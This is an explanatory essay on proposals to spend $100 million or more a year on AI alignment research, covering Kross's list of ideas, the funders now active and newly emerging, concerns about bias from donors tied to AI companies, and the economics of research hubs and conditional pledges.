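# Alignment megaprojects: very large funding proposals for AI safety research and what stands in their way

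## What is an alignment megaproject, and who proposed the idea?

An alignment megaproject is a proposal to advance AI alignment that would need roughly $100 million or more a year, or the powers of a state. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Proposals of this size include a permanent income for everyone in the field, a purpose-built town for its researchers, and a worldwide halt to training large AI models. Most come from two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who worry about advanced AI discuss alignment research and its funding. Nicholas Kross brought the words "alignment" and "megaproject" together in a short list he posted in July 2023.

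Alignment usually means steering AI systems towards the goals, preferences or ethical principles that a person or group intends. *Problems in AI alignment* argues that this definition leaves out the word's technical slant, since people would also like to steer medicines and school curricula in this way, yet nobody speaks of "pharmaceutical alignment". Most alignment work is technical. As Leopold Aschenbrenner explained in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* in March 2023, AI companies at that time asked human raters to give a model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, then trained the model towards the answers the raters liked. This worked well on the models of the day, but it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and people will not reliably manage that with a system far more capable than they are. Much alignment research is a search for ways to extend human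 supervision to such systems, or to supervise them by other means.

### Where the word came from

The term "megaproject" entered this discussion from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. On 5 August 2021, Benjamin Todd, the head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote on Twitter that the movement needed more megaprojects. He wrote that most of its projects could make good use of up to about $10 million a year. Donors were offering more money than projects of that size could absorb, a surplus he called a funding overhang, and he wanted projects that could use about $100 million a year.

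Nathan Young took up the call the next day with a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that asked for candidates. He counted any project that could eventually grow to 100 million dollars, including very small ones that would first have to succeed several times over. The EA Forum's reference entry *Megaprojects* is similarly loose and covers projects that "could deploy" 100 million dollars or more a year, so a plan with two employees and a good argument for growth qualifies. Bent Flyvbjerg and other researchers who study large construction projects had long used the same word for undertakings that tend to finish late and over budget, and one forum reader asked whether the label was meant as a warning. The reply was that it referred only to size, meaning ten to a hundred times the largest grants then going to work on the long-term future.

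AI was a small part of Young's thread. One reader proposed spending $100 million a year on information security, starting with about ten world-class experts who would build secure systems for the movement's organisations and for AI companies such as Anthropic. Another listed AI safety as a possible megaproject but said that people were already working on it, so the main organisations might not be able to use more money.

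In December 2021, *EA megaprojects continued*, by Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues, gave examples of what such sums buy. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, had a budget of 2.5 billion euros in 2019 for 86 institutes, or about 30 million each. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, spends over 90 million dollars a year. Todd's 100 million would therefore fund roughly three Max Planck institutes, or slightly more than one Brookings. Their own list of megaprojects included three to five research institutes on the Max Planck model, with AI safety as one of the subjects, and a university that would offer degrees in alignment. It also included buying promising AI laboratories, as Google did when it bought DeepMind for 500 million dollars in 2014.

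### Short of money or short of people?

A field is funding-constrained if more money would immediately produce more good work, and talent-constrained if it lacks good people. The megaproject idea began as a response to a shortage of people, because money had accumulated while too few people were running projects that could use it. Grimm and colleagues made the same point about effective altruism as a whole, and wrote that trusted senior staff for their proposed think tank might be harder to find than the funding.

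For some years, alignment grantmakers had told the researcher John Wentworth that they funded whatever looked promising and had money left over, so the hard part was using additional money to produce new researchers. On 19 July 2023, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, he reported that this had reversed within a month or two. He said he relied mostly on word of mouth, but one grantmaker's accounts also suggest that money had become scarcer. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and related work, raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Under the new standard, it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. On 3 July 2023, it had just under a million dollars in reserve, about one month's spending.

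However, a rejected grant application is weak evidence of a shortage of money. Some proposals would do harm, and others may be good in ways a grantmaker can't check, so a funder can turn down many people and still be looking for projects to support. Still, uncertain funding has hurt people already in the field. Some gave up prestigious careers for alignment and then waited months for promised grants, while others lent their colleagues cash in the meantime. If this shortage of money lasts, it will lead to a shortage of people.

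Aschenbrenner wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* in March 2023 that OpenAI would love to hire more alignment researchers but that few great ones existed. A reader who had applied to DeepMind's alignment team replied on LessWrong that the team had a small, fixed number of positions. The reader also pointed out that people outside the large companies had no access to models near the frontier and so had to work on toy models or theory, which made it hard to become the kind of researcher the companies wanted. Both accounts can be true, because the field may lack people who can lead a research programme and still have more beginners than positions. In that case, money for salaries and equipment would help the beginners at once, but the leaders would take years to appear.

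How short of people the field is also depends on whom one counts. A commenter on *PSA*, a post arguing that almost nobody works on alignment, objected that its count included people with an ambitious theoretical approach to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) but left out those who build on existing methods, make commercial models more honest, or study how a trained habit carries over to new situations. A funder who accepts the narrow count will think the field has hardly begun, while one who accepts the wider count will see a good deal of work to build on and more places that could use extra money right away.

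By June 2026 the main constraint had shifted again. Austin Chen, who works at the grant platform Manifund, said that month that hiring was the top problem for most AI safety organisations and that he expected the large amounts of incoming funding to make it worse.

### Kross's list

Kross opened with the same question. He thought that most researchers who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously would call the field talent-constrained, and he did not dispute it. But he argued that fixing a talent shortage also requires money. If only very unusual people can contribute, someone has to find or make them, and the programmes that do so may lack funds even where the research does not.

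In the twentieth century, Kross noted, the United States government spared little expense to find good mathematicians and physicists and give them what they needed. He invited readers to imagine the expense account of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who advised much of the American defence establishment, with its consulting trips, flights and wrecked cars. He also pointed out that top basketball teams look into almost anyone over seven feet tall. Alignment has no comparable search for talent. The basketball comparison is weaker than it looks, because height is easy to see, whereas nobody knows how to recognise a great alignment researcher at a distance. It still supports the narrower claim that the field had hardly tried to find such people.

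Kross then asked what a body with vastly more money, such as the federal government, could do. He listed eight things:

1. Pay a basic income, with no end date, to everyone who works solely on alignment.
2. Move every alignment researcher and aspiring researcher on Earth, possibly by force, to one place without the high rents of the San Francisco Bay Area. The funder might have to build the place itself, and could let those it admitted live there rent-free.
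3. Enforce a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data.
4. Found a whole school system, or at least a network of properly funded universities, for alignment and for the style of reasoning in the "Sequences", Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on rationality.
5. Develop talent by extreme means, such as genetic engineering or intensive training from an early age.
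6. Pay for deeper studies of supposedly unteachable abilities, such as "security mindset", the habit of looking for the ways in which a system could fail or come under attack, to learn how far and how fast people can acquire them.
7. Do any of the above with a different balance between Goodharting and missed opportunities.
8. Do all of them at once.

Goodharting means meeting the letter of a measure or funding rule while defeating its purpose. Any scheme that pays people for "working on alignment" will attract some who only appear to be doing so. A funder can tighten its rules and lose good candidates who do not fit them, or relax them and pay more pretenders. Existing grantmakers had settled on one balance between these risks, and Kross thought that a richer funder could afford a different one.

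He said nobody had done these things because the funders were too small. Charitable grantmakers usually practise marginal funding, which means asking what the next dollar will achieve, given everything already funded. He argued that nothing so extreme could be done "on-the-margin" or with less than its full budget. That makes each idea an indivisible project, one that yields little or nothing below a minimum size. He noted that the Long-Term Future Fund "is not the U.S. government". In the spring of 2023 the fund was spending about a million dollars a month, so a single project of $100 million a year would have cost about eight times its total annual spending.

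He then qualified this. He thought some of the ideas could shrink "into mere megaprojects or less", which shows that he placed much of his list above Todd's threshold. A definition by dollars alone does not fit these ideas, because no sum of money by itself gives a charity the power to close other people's data centres. As an example of a smaller version, he suggested that if training programmes for new researchers lack teachers, a funder can pay to train more, and when that shortage ends another will appear elsewhere.

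Kross also added a few much cheaper suggestions of his own, and returned to two of them in a later dialogue, *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*. One was a "formalization office", which would hire mathematics graduate students to check alignment researchers' results and make them rigorous. The other was "Mathopedia", a teaching encyclopedia for the mathematics used in theoretical alignment work. He conceded that neither needs a large budget, though either could grow by paying more people to do the same work.

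Kross guessed that his might be the first list on either forum of projects that would help technical alignment research and that a donor could fund without thinking much about the technical problem itself. He may be right about so narrow a category, but many of the ideas on it were older. Grimm and colleagues had proposed institutes and a university in 2021. In April 2023 *Some lesser-known megaproject ideas*, a joke list, had suggested genetically engineering octopuses for intelligence and alignment, as well as a large set of fellowships to turn bioethicists into AI ethicists. Kross added the single focus on alignment and refused to start from what existing donors could pay.

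### Four kinds of help

Six of the eight entries describe something to do, and the other two vary or combine those six. The six fall into four kinds, each based on a different view of what holds alignment research back.

| Kind | Entries on Kross's list | What it takes to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting existing researchers | Basic income | Security and free time for people already able to do the work |
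| Gathering them | Relocation to one cheap place | Daily contact between researchers, at a rent they can afford |
| Producing more of them | Schools and universities; extreme talent development; studies of what people can learn | Able people |
| Slowing AI development | Shutdown of large training runs | Time |

Support and gathering make sense if the right people already exist and work below their capacity. Producing more researchers directly addresses the diagnosis that the field is short of talent, and half of Kross's concrete proposals aim to do this, but it is also the slowest approach. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* objects that advanced AI will probably arrive before anyone could raise a new generation of researchers, so it considers ways to make adults more intelligent instead.

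Unlike the other proposals, a shutdown would add no researchers or results. It would mainly require political authority, since someone would have to compel companies and other states to obey. But it could decide whether the slow measures are worth starting, because it could give them time to work. A school founded today may help a great deal with a problem that becomes critical in thirty years, but not with one that becomes critical in five. Kross's last entry, to do everything together, therefore makes more sense than its place at the end of the list suggests.

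### Later lists

Later writers kept most of these aims and attached numbers or first steps to them. Kross had asked for more talent in general. In November 2025, a writer who uses the name GradientDissenter published *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, which suggests hiring, in the most optimistic case, about 50 exceptional people at $100 million a year each, the pay Meta had offered to AI researchers, and perhaps 200 more people. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that a funder pay for a small trial first, then a larger one, and make a $108 million grant only if the results keep improving with scale.

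Chen's list of June 2026 has sixteen entries, which are much smaller than Kross's proposals. He suggests that someone buy a cheap campus instead of building a network of universities. He would not move the whole field to a new town, as Kross would have, but would help people with visas, housing and jobs so that they can come to the United States, perhaps to the Bay Area, whose rents Kross wanted to escape. To find talent, he proposes a single interview whose results go to many employers, and an introductory conference for 2,000 to 4,000 people that could pay for itself through tickets and sponsors. Chen advises anyone who takes up an idea to look for a set of actions they could carry out themselves without permission, whereas Kross's thought experiment began with the powers of the American government.

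Of Kross's four kinds of megaproject, slowing AI development has the weakest counterpart among the proposals that start small. The closest idea on Chen's list is a union of employees at the leading AI companies, which might press the companies to delay dangerous capabilities. Chen says it is very unclear whether such a union is feasible or would do any good.

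## Who could pay for one, and what do they fund now?

In September 2025 the forum writer Stephen McAleese estimated that organisations working explicitly on AI safety had about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy and other non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. AI safety is a wider field than alignment, so fewer than 600 people do alignment research in the narrow sense. Aschenbrenner estimated in his March 2023 essay that there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable.

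If each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's headcount costs $200,000 a year in salary, overheads and computing, which is only an assumption, the field spends about $220 million a year. AI companies pay part of that for their own staff. A single project at Todd's threshold of $100 million a year would increase the field's spending by nearly half.

### The money that disappeared in 2022

Most of the money behind Todd's funding overhang belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange he founded. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation opened the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and listed AI among its main interests.

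FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that FTX's collapse hurt charities that had relied on promised grants. It also hurt some charities that had already received their money, because the bankruptcy led to clawbacks. The people winding up a company can demand the return of gifts it made before it failed, so that they can repay more to its creditors. A charity that has already spent such a gift on salaries must find the money elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund adopted its stricter standard in the same months, so even researchers who had never dealt with FTX found it harder to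 get funding.

Effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research charity Wild Animal Initiative (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press via KSL, November 2026). Alignment researchers have found this hard to do because only one large funder remained after 2022.

### Coefficient Giving

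That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up to give away his Facebook fortune. KSL reported that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement. That is an average of about $650 million a year across all causes. A March comparison by Transformer implies a total of only about $4 billion, perhaps because the larger figure includes pledges or other donors' money.

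Coefficient's growth does not necessarily mean more money for alignment. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds work on global health and poverty, to $1 billion, and said it expected much more money for such work. Its largest AI safety grants are far smaller. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Even if that grant covered a single year, a megaproject would need almost three like it annually.

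In October 2025 Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It has since divided its work into funds for separate causes, and anyone who gives more than $250,000 a year can join one. This makes it easier for a new donor to give a lot quickly, but Coefficient's staff may also choose where that money goes.

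### The UK Alignment Project

Governments fund alignment research too, on a smaller scale. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million, roughly the size of Redwood's one grant. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that total.

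The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals. AISI funded 60 projects, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

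AISI had offered up to £1 million per project. The average grant was at most £450,000, which assumes AISI spent all £27 million on the first round. At £450,000 each, the 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI turned down would have cost another £18 million. A richer funder could have supported all of them and still spent far less than $100 million. To spend that much, it would have needed to find good work among the roughly 700 applications that AISI rejected at the first stage, or attract larger proposals.

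The winners suggest that money can draw in able people from other fields:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, will use the theory of incentives and information to study how people might control AI systems. One of their subjects is "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which no employer can do with a person, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.
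- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether this lets developers steer training towards safer results.
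- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own.

AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

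### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds part of OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". That is roughly 700 times what the Alignment Project has to spend, but not all of it is for safety. The Foundation made the pledge in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its legal form and the Foundation received a 26% stake. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said it would invest at least $1 billion that year, as Observer reported. The stake was then worth around $130 billion.

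The Foundation's past giving was far smaller. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, and about a quarter of that went to two grants: $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning systems more capable than people, and $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations.

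Several of the Foundation's programmes in 2026 have had aims other than alignment research. It launched one on Alzheimer's disease in April. In September it announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, which *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) presented as a way to speed up research on many diseases. One of the projects will collect open data on how the body absorbs small molecules, so that drug developers can predict failures earlier. In October *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts organisations and news outlets. The September and October grants together are worth more than four times the community grants of 2025, and none of that money pays for alignment research.

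Alignment would have to come under the AI resilience programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads. The programme covers model safety, but also protecting young users and preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. If a tenth of the $1 billion planned for 2026, or $100 million, went to alignment, the Foundation would be funding a megaproject by Todd's measure.

The Foundation cannot yet sell its stake on a stock exchange, because OpenAI has not listed its shares. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in November 2026 that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of that year and reported that investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected. The company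 had cut the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it. SpaceX set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Three promises could turn Anthropic shares into charitable money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms of each. The estimates in the table use slightly different share prices because the stock moved a lot in its first days.

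| Promise | Estimated value | How firm it is | When money could flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a company it wholly owns | No timetable |
| Employees' gifts, with a company match | $23 billion plus $53 billion at about $95 a share | Staff have pledged shares; Anthropic adds one or three shares for each | Mostly from spring 2027 |
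| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not legally binding | Some shares after about 180 days, the rest after up to a year |

The co-founders' pledge is the largest and the weakest of the three. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but Anthropic described these promises to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. The pledge's value also changes with the company's valuation. In March 2026, Transformer calculated that the pledge was worth $37.8 billion. By late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gave a figure twice as high, and the November share sale raised it to $112 billion.

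The Public Benefit Fund is firmer, because Anthropic has already contributed the shares, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. But the fund has no particular connection to alignment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explained that the company keeps safety research in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. For the fund, Anthropic mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI.

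Its other recent gifts follow the same pattern, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending.

Alignment is more likely to benefit from the employees, who choose their own causes. About half the staff take part in the giving programme, and many of them have links to effective altruism, which already treats AI safety as a priority. But some of the money may take years to arrive, because employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, which gives them the tax benefit at once and lets them pick charities later. The law sets no deadline for these funds to pay out.

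Together the three promises cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Those shares are worth about $300 billion at the company's first public valuation of $1.5 trillion. A thousandth of that would pay for the whole AI safety field for more than a year, based on the rough estimate that the field spends $220 million annually.

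### Berger's $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. The figure covers every kind of charity. It comes from a model, depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and is not a pledge from any donor. Stan noted that the projection appeared only in that interview and that her publication had not verified it.

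In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had already made a similar estimate, that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. This only mildly supports Berger's figure, since both estimates depend on the same few share prices and largely on the same promises. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so another $40 billion would be an increase of about 6%. An alignment megaproject would need 0.25% of that increase.

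People who study or distribute such gifts doubt that the money will arrive so smoothly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expected the sense of danger around AI to give this generation more urgency. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he thought Anthropic's founders would eventually follow through. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, said that distributing the money is hard in itself, and a shortage of experienced grantmakers makes it harder.

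The money is also at risk of a sudden collapse like that of FTX in 2022. If AI shares fall sharply, the Anthropic pledges, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of the new donors Coefficient hopes to attract will all shrink at once. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and writes on the EA Forum, pointed out that, unlike with FTX, charities would not have to return money they had already received, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. This favours projects that a donor can pay for in advance, such as a building, over those that need new money every year. Kross's permanent income for researchers would need an endowment large enough to survive a crash.

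### Would donors from AI companies bias the research?

Much of this money would come from people who own shares in the companies that alignment researchers study and criticise. One commenter on the EA Forum predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would prefer charities that suit their interests. On this view, money will go to groups that test models, do technical research or write moderate rules, and not to groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want to stop more powerful AI from being developed. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

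A funder may refuse to back a campaign because they think it will fail, so a refusal does not prove bias. But shareholders in AI companies do have a financial interest, and it affects the four kinds of megaproject unequally. A basic income, a research town or a university for alignment would cost them nothing beyond the donation, while a worldwide halt to large training runs would probably reduce the value of everything they had left to give. Anthropic has also ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, which removes one way of working towards a halt.

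Funders can also be biased without trying to protect an investment. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. He may well be right, and many people in AI safety agree with him. If Anthropic's employees give billions to organisations whose staff share their outlook, that outlook will dominate the field, and researchers who think it mistaken will struggle to find support.

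One reply to this worry comes from Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, who said he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. The number of staff may also help, since Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees will make more varied bets than a single foundation would if they choose charities separately. That advantage disappears if most of them let Coefficient choose. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, have moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but this doesn't widen the range of people who decide where the money goes.

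Recipients can also refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published no policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might review it.

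Rules like METR's protect an evaluator's independence, but they also limit how much of the new wealth it can accept. They are easier to apply to a donation from an executive than to a grant from a fund to which hundreds of employees have contributed. An evaluator that wanted to refuse both would need money from donors who made their fortunes outside AI companies, or from a public programme that AI companies do not help fund. The UK Alignment Project would not qualify, since OpenAI supplied about a fifth of its budget.

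## Why can such projects not simply start small?

A donor with a share of the new AI wealth could pay for some of Kross's ideas outright, but a careful donor would want to try them cheaply first. Kross thought ideas this extreme needed full funding, although he allowed that some could be scaled down. A project may be hard to shrink for three reasons. It may have large fixed costs, or it may attract people only if many others join. It may also have to bind people who would rather stay out, and only this kind of project requires the powers of a state.

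### Fixed costs

A fixed cost is one that a project must pay whatever its size. A new town needs roads, water and sewers before the first researcher moves in, and a school needs a building whether it has ten pupils or three hundred. Some projects with high fixed costs deliver nothing until they are complete. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Four Ways to Scale Up*, gave the example of a dam, which is useless when 95% finished.

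Kross's school system is less like a dam than like Flyvbjerg's first megaproject, a billion-dollar education programme in Nepal that included 20,000 new schools and classrooms. He and the architect Hans Lauritz Jørgensen chose three basic designs to suit mountainsides of different steepness. The programme covered 19 districts in its first year and all 75 by 2004, years ahead of schedule. Each school could open as soon as it was ready, and the planners used what they learned in one district to improve the next. Most of the fixed cost was in the individual schools, so a funder who wanted a network of alignment schools could begin with one.

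However, everyone in Nepal knew what a primary school was for, whereas nobody has shown what an alignment school should teach. Its founders might wait ten years to learn whether their pupils had become good researchers, and until then they would not know whether the school was worth copying.

A research town is harder to divide, but a funder can avoid much of the initial expense by renting rooms in an existing college or hotel and adding new buildings in stages. Tesla began production in the first finished part of its Nevada battery factory in 2015, and had completed only three of 21 planned blocks when it held the grand opening in July 2016. Building in stages spreads the cost of construction, but it does not give people a reason to move to a research town that is still half empty.

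### Critical mass

A hub, where many researchers in one field live and work near each other, is attractive mainly because of who else is there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that moving costs each researcher the equivalent of $40,000 a year in lost income, distance from family and damage to a partner's career, and that each colleague present is worth $100 a year to everyone else through quick feedback and chance collaborations. In a hub of *n* people, each person's net gain is then roughly 100*n* − 40,000 dollars a year, so each person benefits only if the hub has more than about 400 people.

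| People in the hub | Net gain per person per year | Net gain for everyone per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −$35,000 | −$1.75 million |
| 100 | −$30,000 | −$3 million |
| 200 | −$20,000 | −$4 million |
| 400 | $0 | $0 |
| 800 | $40,000 | $32 million |

A pilot with 50 people leaves each participant $35,000 a year worse off. A funder who assumes the same result per person at full size will expect 800 people to lose a total of $28 million a year, but they would gain $32 million. Expanding cautiously makes the project look even worse, because the total loss keeps growing until the hub has 200 people.

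But a hub that could never succeed might produce the same pilot results. If researchers gain nothing from colleagues beyond the first 300, because they have no time to talk to more, each researcher's benefit stops rising at $30,000 a year and the hub loses money at every size. So the organisers of a failed pilot can't just say it was too small. They would need to show that each researcher's benefit rose as others joined. In the example, growth from 25 people to 50 should raise it by $2,500 a year, which would be very hard to detect when some researchers have a good year and others a bad one.

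It may be better to keep the number of people high and shorten their stay. In the example, moving for a year costs 50 people a total of $2 million, while moving for a month costs 500 people about $1.7 million. The larger group would experience something like a full hub, although a month may be too short for serious collaborations to form.

The example also suggests that a hub may need far less than the government-sized budget Kross imagined. If it grew by 100 people a year and the funder covered everyone's losses, the funder would spend $3 million in the first year, $4 million in the second and $3 million in the third. After that the hub would pay for itself. The total of $10 million is a tenth of the $100 million that Todd's threshold implies for a single year. The hard part would be convincing the first 100 people that another 300 would follow.

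### Conditional commitments

People can solve this problem by promising to act only if enough others promise too. In 2001 Jason Sorens proposed that American libertarians gather in one small state, and that each pledge to move once 20,000 had signed. In Slate's *The Libertarian Plan to Take Control of New Hampshire*, he called this an "I will if you will" idea and credited it with part of the scheme's success. Reason's *Free State Project Participants* explained that the condition protected signers from arriving almost alone.

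The Free State Project also recruited people to move early. When about 7,500 people had signed the main pledge, it completed a list of 1,000 who agreed to move within two years regardless of how many others signed, according to Reason's *Free State Update*. These early movers gave later arrivals a community to join. On 3 February 2016 the project announced that it had reached 20,000 signatures and that signers had five years to move. More than 2,000 people had already moved, Motherboard reported.

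Twenty-five years after the project began, its organisers estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 participants had moved to New Hampshire, according to the Concord Monitor, or 30% to 50% of the number who had pledged to. At the same rate, an alignment hub that needed 400 people would have to collect between 800 and about 1,300 signatures, which is more than the roughly 600 full-time technical researchers in AI safety. The libertarians also took about fifteen years to reach their target, and many alignment researchers doubt they have that long. But a hub needs far fewer people, and a funder could pay for their moves. Each signer could also put down a deposit and lose it if they didn't move after the hub reached its threshold.

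Economists have studied the same problem in fundraising. If a project needs a minimum sum and nobody else is giving, a small donation achieves nothing, so everyone may hold back even when they all want the project to succeed. Andreoni's *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising* adds fixed costs to the standard model of giving and uses them to explain why campaigns often start with a large gift from one donor.

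List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the theory on 3,000 households in Florida. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help a university research centre buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. The two groups at 67% gave a total of $3,260, while the two at 10% gave $581, and only the groups at 67% reached their targets. Half the groups were also promised a refund if their group fell short. This raised total gifts by only 21% and had no clear effect on how many people gave.

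Giving $40 to a university is very different from moving house, and a large first gift may also reassure donors that someone has checked the project. Still, the experiment suggests that a visible start matters more than a guarantee against failure. A funder planning a hub might first recruit several well-known research teams, then announce that it will pay everyone's moving costs once 500 people have signed. It would have to keep the money available but would spend very little if fewer than 500 people signed.

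### Compulsion

Kross suggested that a government might force researchers to move to one place. A conditional pledge makes this unnecessary if the hub is good, because once it is full, the people there have a reason to stay. A halt to large training runs gives companies the opposite incentive. Each company has more to gain from breaking its promise as more of its rivals stop, because if only one company continues, it can take the lead in the industry.

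Conditional promises might still help start a halt, since each company could agree to stop on the day its rivals did. Keeping the halt going would require someone to detect and punish violations. A halt that covered only half the industry could also achieve much less than half the benefit, because less careful developers might take the lead. For the same reason, a small voluntary pause is a poor test of a universal one. Kross's doubt about starting small applies better to a halt than to any other idea on his list.

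### What marginal funding misses

Charitable grantmakers usually ask what each additional sum of money will achieve, and even a good indivisible project will usually fail that test. Suppose a research town would cost $100 million, would be useless until it was finished, and would then do as much good as $150 million of ordinary grants. A funder who considers one million at a time will see no benefit from the first 99. The funder will therefore spend each million elsewhere and never build the town, even though it would have done more good for the same money.

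To avoid this mistake, a funder can compare the whole $100 million with everything else it could buy. This test is hard to pass because a very large project displaces many grants, including some good ones, while a small new grant only has to be better than the weakest grant the funder would otherwise make. A project that cost $100 million a year would take about 15% of what Coefficient Giving gives to all its causes in an average year. Some of that money might have to come from global health, where the effects of grants are easier to predict.

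A funder with several causes may therefore be right to keep judging its spending by what the next dollar would achieve. It can move money when one cause runs out of good projects and stop funding a project that disappoints, whereas a half-built town leaves it with nothing. Also, if the town in the example has only an even chance of working, its expected value falls to that of $75 million in ordinary grants, and the funder should refuse.

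The case for the town is stronger for a donor who supports only alignment and has already funded every good small proposal, because the remaining alternatives are weak. The funding overhang Todd described in 2021 was a surplus of this kind, and the shares promised by Anthropic's founders and staff could create another.

### The record of very large projects

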